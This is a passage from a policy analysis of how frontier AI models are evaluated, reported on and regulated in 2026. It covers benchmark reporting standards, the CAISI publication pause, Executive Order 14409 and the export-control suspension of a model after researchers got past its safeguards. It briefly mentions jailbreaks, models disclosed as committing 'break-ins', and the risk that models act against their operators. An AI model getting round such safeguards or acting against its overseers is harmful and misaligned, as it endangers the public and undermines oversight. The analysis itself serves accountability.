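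| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts and tools | Whether a low score might reflect refusals or a poor set-up |
| Model performance | Typical or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Whether luck or one favourable setting explains the result |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why there were none | What "better than experts" means |
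| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, forecasts, time allowed for review, and disagreements | Whether the results could have affected the decision to release |

SecureBio's World Class Bio exam shows why such details matter. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score of 68% is almost 15 points above GPT-5.5's, but SecureBio put the improvement at about nine. If each of the 96 answers is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the difference is roughly

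√(0.532 × 0.468 / 96 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 96) ≈ 7 percentage points

A gain of 15 points is about twice the standard error and probably real, while a gain of nine could easily be due to chance. This standard error assumes that the two models' answers are independent, but both models faced the same questions, so the true standard error is probably smaller. Readers could probably tell which gain to believe if they knew exactly which version of GPT-5.5 each comparison used.

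*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives another example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI had changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but nobody could compare the score with earlier ones without knowing exactly what had changed.

Some of the required details could be dangerous to publish. STREAM suggests that the developer leave these out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This seems a sensible compromise, provided the body is competent and free to say that it disagrees.

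STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test itself. A developer could meet every requirement with an exam that has nothing to do with weapons, though the section on threat relevance would make this easier to notice. The first version also has only preliminary guidance on human uplift studies, which test more directly than exams whether a model helps people build weapons.

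### How much do reports leave out?

No published study seems to have graded system cards against the STREAM standard. STREAM says that model reports often omit basic facts about methods, but it bases this on earlier critiques, not on a systematic count.

The best broad evidence comes from Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*. They built a tool that gathers published test results from many sources and checks what information accompanies each one. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that:

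- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports lacked at least one basic setting that someone would need to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length.
- Where a developer and an outside group had reported comparable results, the outside reports included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' included none.
- The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for.
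- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

The last finding is the most worrying. Readers almost never have a second result to compare with the first, and when they do, the two differ noticeably about half the time. Different settings could explain many of these disagreements, but readers can't check this when reports omit the settings.

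The figures on missing information probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the tool relies on existing databases and automatic extraction and may miss a setting disclosed late in a long system card. Most of the benchmarks are also unrelated to national security. But independent checks of results may be even rarer in security testing, because evaluators keep their most sensitive tasks private and few outsiders can test an unreleased model.

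### Reasons to publish and reasons to withhold

Publication lets outsiders correct mistakes. METR caught Anthropic's mistake over a missing survey response only because it could read the company's argument in detail. Outsiders can also replicate published tests, as Japan's AI Safety Institute did when it ran its own tests of GLM-5.3 after CAISI published an assessment. Publication also gives people a reason to trust a reassuring result. STREAM cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

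There are also good reasons to withhold some things:

- **Hazardous detail.** A working jailbreak or a way past DNA screening would help attackers directly.
- **Leaked tasks.** Published questions can contaminate the training data of later models.
- **Trade secrets.** A full account of a model's training or internals could help competitors.
- **Intelligence value.** A detailed assessment could show an adversary which attacks a government can detect. An intelligence agency might also want to use a flaw that a model has found before anyone fixes it.

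The reasons for withholding information mostly apply to particular details, not whole reports. An attacker gains little from knowing that a model scored 53% on a private exam, or that the evaluators had five days to test it. The main exception is a result that draws attention to a capable model with weak safeguards, because attackers can learn from it which model to try. But defenders and customers may also need to know that the model's safeguards are weak.

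In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure", according to UK AISI's summary. Evaluators would clearly explain a test's purpose and method, but withhold sensitive weapons and hacking datasets and what they had learned about jailbreaks.

This works well for hazardous details and leaked tasks, because most evaluators would agree on what to remove. It is harder for trade secrets and intelligence, because the party that wants to withhold the information is often the only one that knows how sensitive it is, and may also be embarrassed by the result. An independent body that has seen the full evidence could at least say whether the omissions change the conclusion, as STREAM recommends and SecureBio already does for its own redactions.

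### What happened to CAISI's reports in 2026?

On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was still expected to test models internally and work with other agencies.

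It is unclear exactly which reports the instruction covers. Gizmodo's account of the Journal's story refers to reports on CAISI's model reviews in general. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a halt to public reports on the capabilities of "leading AI models", which might exclude models well behind the frontier.

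Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June to ask them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported the National Security Agency's role in testing but argued that open findings help other researchers. He noted that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

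CAISI nevertheless published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. All three models are Chinese, and CAISI had judged the first two to be behind the American frontier. The simplest explanation is that the pause applied mainly to the most advanced American models. But officials may have made an exception for Chinese models after complaints like Budd's, or lifted part of the pause without announcing it.

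CAISI has published the three assessments and has a draft guide to uplift studies open for comment, so the Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November overstates the change when it says that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". There is better support for the story's report that Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

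The instruction probably changed less than the headlines suggested, because most of CAISI's findings were already private. By May, it had completed more than 40 evaluations but published reports on only a handful of models. The pause still matters because it made CAISI less likely to start reporting on American models just as they were becoming much better at hacking.

A lack of staff and leadership may also have held back publication. ABC News reported that the centre receives $10 million a year. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

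Control over publication had also moved towards the White House. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre, Reuters reported in October, citing The Information. In November the Pentagon's chief information officer replaced Cairncross (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). It is too early to know whether the change will affect what the centre publishes.

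### The unpublished testing framework

The government has also kept the rules for its new testing process secret. The White House met an internal deadline of 1 August to finish a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. It showed the framework to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

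Several groups have asked for its release. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, filed a freedom of information request on 7 August and had sued by the start of September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Its complaint describes a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, also wrote to the White House in September.

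The lawsuit initially seemed to be working, and by mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, says the records revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the identity of the "trusted partners", and the terms on which companies could join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse.

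The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so the framework can't bar all such sharing.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 remaining records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported that these include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld the document under three exemptions, which broadly protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal discussions. It also said it couldn't reasonably separate out any part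 for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. As of early November, the framework was still secret.

The claim about internal discussions seems weak because the document is finished and officials have previewed it to companies, although the companies may have seen only part of it. The case for classification is stronger, because adversaries would learn from a published capability threshold what the government considers dangerous, and a developer could try to keep its model's score just below the threshold.

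According to Stan's article, the coalition's main objection is that secrecy favours the largest developers, because they know the rules and their smaller competitors don't. This is a serious problem for a small company building a closed model, because it may not know whether the government will want to test the model. The argument is weaker for open-source developers, since the White House has excluded open-weight models from the voluntary testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). But those developers can't read the terms of the exclusion or judge how long it will last.

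The government could probably answer most of these objections by publishing the procedure and keeping the threshold secret. Tax authorities similarly publish the rules for an audit but not the formula for choosing whom to audit. Developers would then know who tests a model, how long a review takes and how to dispute a result, but not what score would trigger a review.

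## What do developers and governments do with the results?

Developers decide for themselves whether to release a model, so a third-party evaluation usually has an effect only if the developer acts on the results. Most leading developers have published policies that commit them to certain steps when a model reaches a given level of ability. In 2026 the US government also began to influence releases. In June it imposed controls that took two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days, and it then asked OpenAI to release its next model to a small group of companies before releasing it to the public.

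### From a score to a decision

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers. Most of them rely on capability thresholds, levels at which a specific ability would pose a severe risk and require new protections. The protections include tighter security for the model's weights and limits on how people can use the model. Developers revise their policies, so these examples come from the versions METR compared:

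| Policy | Example of a threshold | What the developer does at that level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | "High" in cyber: the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | Puts safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | "Critical" in cyber: the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Puts safeguards in place during development as well |
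| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction | Applies stricter security and stricter safeguards against misuse |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | The model could help with major cyberattacks enough to cause severe harm | Shows that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level before wide release |

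The thresholds are written as descriptions, so someone at the company has to judge whether numerical test results meet them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), for example, explains why the company placed the model below "Critical". In tests on the Chromium and Firefox web browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself "under the conditions tested". A larger computing budget or better tools might have changed that result. OpenAI acknowledged that thresholds can't cover every way of using a model, and gave this as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

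A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter weapons safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

Anthropic acted more drastically in April 2026, withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could quickly find and exploit critical flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The company gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI chose a tiered release for its specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

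Restricting a model this way gives defenders a head start. If open-weight models match closed ones after four to seven months, as UK AISI estimated for cyber capabilities, defenders have roughly that long before attackers can download an equally capable model without safeguards. Anthropic also used the time to prepare safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with filters against hacking. It gave trusted partners Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

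UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and published its results in April, but Anthropic itself seems to have decided to restrict the model. No outside evaluator had the power to require the restriction or prevent a wider release.

### Has an outside finding ever changed a release?

Outside findings have led developers to change their models and safeguards several times, although the public evidence varies in quality:

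- SecureBio's discovery that GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused requests to evade DNA screening led OpenAI to correct the model before release. This is the best-documented case, because SecureBio published the dates and the refusal rates before and after.
- In September 2025 NIST reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements as a result of research by CAISI and UK AISI.
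- Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. Their report led to the government's intervention and to a new filter.
- OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during talks with US officials, its chief executive told CNBC, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*. He didn't describe any of them, so nobody outside can tell whether test results prompted them or whether they mattered.

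The publicly known changes that developers have made in response to outside evaluations were to safeguards or security. Developers can often fix problems with these in days, which suits the short period evaluators get before a release. A dangerous ability is much harder to remove, and a developer who learns of one late has to choose between adding safeguards, restricting access and delaying the release. No public account seems to describe a developer cancelling a release because of an outside evaluation. This is weak evidence that no developer has done so, since developers have little reason to announce a model they decided not to release.

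### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and its section on frontier models describes this process:

1. Several agencies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
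2. The NSA director makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the White House science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A developer can ask whether a model is covered while still developing it.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get early access so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.
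5. The developer decides when to release the model to everyone else. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the government used all 30 days and the partners got the model 30 days before the public, the public would get it 60 days after the government did.

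The order sets no test that a covered model must pass and no penalties for a developer that stays out of the process. It also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court, so a company that disputes the NSA's determination can't use the order to challenge it.

The licensing clause means only that its section of the order can't be the legal basis for a licence. Agencies keep the powers that other laws give them, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

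### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export controls can require a company to get a licence before it shares technology with foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls in this way.

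The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of the report by Amazon's researchers. The researchers' prompts had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

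Anthropic replied that the technique added almost nothing to what people could already do. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration. If these results are right, the marginal risk was very low, whatever the report showed about the filters. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but most of the comparison models are public, so other researchers who have the Amazon report could check it.

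The government may have had other evidence. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that NSA reviewers, as well as Amazon executives, had raised concerns. But the government didn't publish its reasoning, so outsiders can compare Anthropic's case only with news reports.

The two sides settled the matter over the next two and a half weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passed blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

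The agreement had drawbacks. The new filter blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and some users complained that basic biology questions no longer worked, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research.

The episode also showed that there is no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their draft would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. Suspending a model would be much easier to defend if the cause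 were a universal jailbreak that exposed Mythos-level hacking, which would score high on both.

In its June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and fair procedures, but argued that this order had followed no such procedures.

### GPT-5.6's limited release

OpenAI was the next developer to face restrictions. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked it to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the government's first such request to an American company before a launch.

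On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, which the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But OpenAI's announcement described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Informing officials would leave the choice of companies to OpenAI, while seeking their approval would give the government a say in it.

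*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that CAISI then did more testing and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The company had accepted the delay as a short-term step but said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it denies the best tools to ordinary users, businesses and cyber defenders.

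The public can't tell what the 13 days achieved. CAISI published no report on GPT-5.6, and Altman's account of "many changes" is too vague to assess. The extra testing may have found a serious fault, or the delay may have mainly given officials time to become comfortable with the release.

In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models first, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases.

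The US administration finished its voluntary testing framework at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed break-ins by their models. The framework's text is still secret. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests but did not immediately explain which measures they would use or how they would report results.

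### Which government tests first?

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the United States had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which cited Politico. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quoted another reason, "Because they're American companies".

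The security argument has some merit. A model that finds flaws in widely used software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government might reasonably want to repair its own networks before anyone else gets the model. But UK AISI is an ally's testing body with a long record of handling unreleased models. If the US review takes 30 days and the company releases the model soon afterwards, British testers have little time to find faults that the Americans missed. Testing in parallel would avoid this, but it would give two governments the model at the same time.

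The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI later published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the institute couldn't have insisted on access, because it needs the companies' consent, and the US government can ask them to refuse, as it did in September.

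### Is this voluntary cooperation or licensing?

The administration says developers can release what they like without government permission. A White House official, speaking to Axios about GPT-5.6, said "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely. The order's text supports this, since it makes participation optional and attaches no penalty to refusing.

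Developers also have their own reasons to cooperate. Government testers have classified knowledge that companies lack, and a company whose model later causes harm will be in a better position if officials have examined the model. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the limited release. CAISI has tested models by agreement since 2024, and few people described that testing as licensing.

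Critics reply that a request is less voluntary when the official making it has just shown what can happen to a company that displeases the government. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), published on the day of GPT-5.6's limited release, argued that the order had created an involuntary licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same case in more detail. It argues that officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and notes that OpenAI agreed to a limited release two weeks after the government had suspended Anthropic's models. The criticism isn't simply partisan, since the Foundation leans right and the Center leans left.

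The Center for American Progress is most worried about abuse. An administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or delay a company it dislikes while approving a rival. Anthropic's case gives this concern some basis, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in February after it refused to supply a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But OpenAI soon faced restrictions too, which makes retaliation against Anthropic a less convincing explanation of the whole policy. The Center also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

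The White House seems right about the text of the order, but its practical effect in June and July seems to have been what the critics described. The best evidence of whether developers need permission, as they would under a licence, would be what happens to one that declines the tests and releases a covered model anyway. No developer is publicly known to have tried. Until one does, companies have to guess, and most will probably be cautious after what happened to Fable 5. The government has also begun to use firmer language. On 9 October a new White House task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, the Straits Times reported.

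Another objection is that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. If its benchmark is poor, it will misjudge every model, and no outside check would reveal the mistake. The NSA also hacks foreign networks to gather intelligence, so it may prefer to leave some flaws unfixed or to have a powerful model to itself for longer.

The combination is not unusual. The US Food and Drug Administration writes rules for testing drugs and also decides whether a drug has met them, but drug companies can read the rules and appeal to a court. The NSA's role is harder to accept because the threshold is classified and developers have no formal appeal. The order requires the NSA director to consult other agencies, which may catch some mistakes, but they all answer to the same president. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a set of proposals from the Federation of American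 Scientists for strengthening the order, argues that safety should rest on evidence people can verify, and not entirely on faith in institutions. A security-cleared panel from outside the NSA could check the benchmark without publishing it.

### What the law requires elsewhere

No US or British law requires outside testing of a frontier model before release. The European Union comes closest:

| Place | Outside testing | Other main duties | Penalties |
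|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Usually required of developers that sign the code of practice | Assess and reduce the most serious risks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| California (SB 53) | Not required, but developers must disclose it | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Not required | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
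| United Kingdom | Voluntary | None specific to frontier models | None |
| United States (Executive Order 14409) | Voluntary | None | None in the order |

Under the EU code, a developer should have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each serious risk the code covers. The developer can skip outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. It can also go ahead without it if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

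The exception for failed searches makes sense given the shortage of evaluators, but it gives a reluctant developer a reason not to search hard. Signing the code is also optional. A developer that doesn't sign must still evaluate its models under the AI Act, but can propose another way of doing so. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model for its own evaluation and, in serious cases, restrict the model or take it off the market. Unlike the US controls on Fable 5, these powers come from a public statute written for AI models.

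California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its full requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must explain how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, and report with each new model how much those evaluators were involved. A company can comply by reporting that it used none. This is weaker than requiring outside testing, but it does require companies to disclose when they choose to go without it, and they can be fined for false statements about testing.

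New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Congress might override both state laws. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single federal law because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. California's and New York's laws are now similar enough that the cost to frontier developers is probably modest. An override would remove two of the few binding duties, so its merits depend heavily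 on what Congress puts in their place.

### Proposals for a federal law

Several proposals would replace the current arrangements with a statute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory risk assessments, testing by outsiders and evaluators based inside the companies. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

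The waiting period would fill a gap in Executive Order 14409, which concerns sharing models with others, not using them internally. A developer can use a model internally for months without releasing it, and most of the risk that the model might act against its operators arises during that use. Evaluators would also get much more time than the week or two they often have now. But a company would have a strong incentive to argue that its new model was not "much stronger", so the law would need a good measure of capability. Evaluators are finding the newest models increasingly hard to measure.

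*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another November proposal, follows the example of nuclear safety and biosafety. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards, as biosafety levels do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences.

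This plan would separate setting the standard from judging models against it, which answers one of the main objections to the NSA's role. The agencies would also have to publish the levels within six months, so developers would know what to expect. The comparison with germs is limited because the danger of a known virus is fairly stable, while a model can become more dangerous when someone gives it better tools or more computing power. Examiners would therefore have to reassess a model's level regularly, including after release.

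Members of Congress were still working on the details in November. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes principles that the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published in October. Three House members from both parties released their own outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In September, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. It also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

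Opponents argue that such rules would protect companies that are already ahead. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing could become a barrier to the next generation of innovators, and favors standards that industry develops through experience. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Amodei's company would certainly find the rules easier to follow than a new competitor would. If outside testing and the staff to support it cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million.

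This is a better reason to design the rules carefully than to have none. The current system also favours large companies, which can send technical experts to Washington for weeks and have seen a framework that their smaller rivals haven't. A public fund could pay for testing so that the cost doesn't fall hardest on small developers. Lawmakers could also exempt small companies, as California largely does with its revenue limit. But the danger depends on what a model can do, and a small company might one day build a very capable one. A capability threshold would cover that company, but someone would have to test its model first to know whether the threshold applied.
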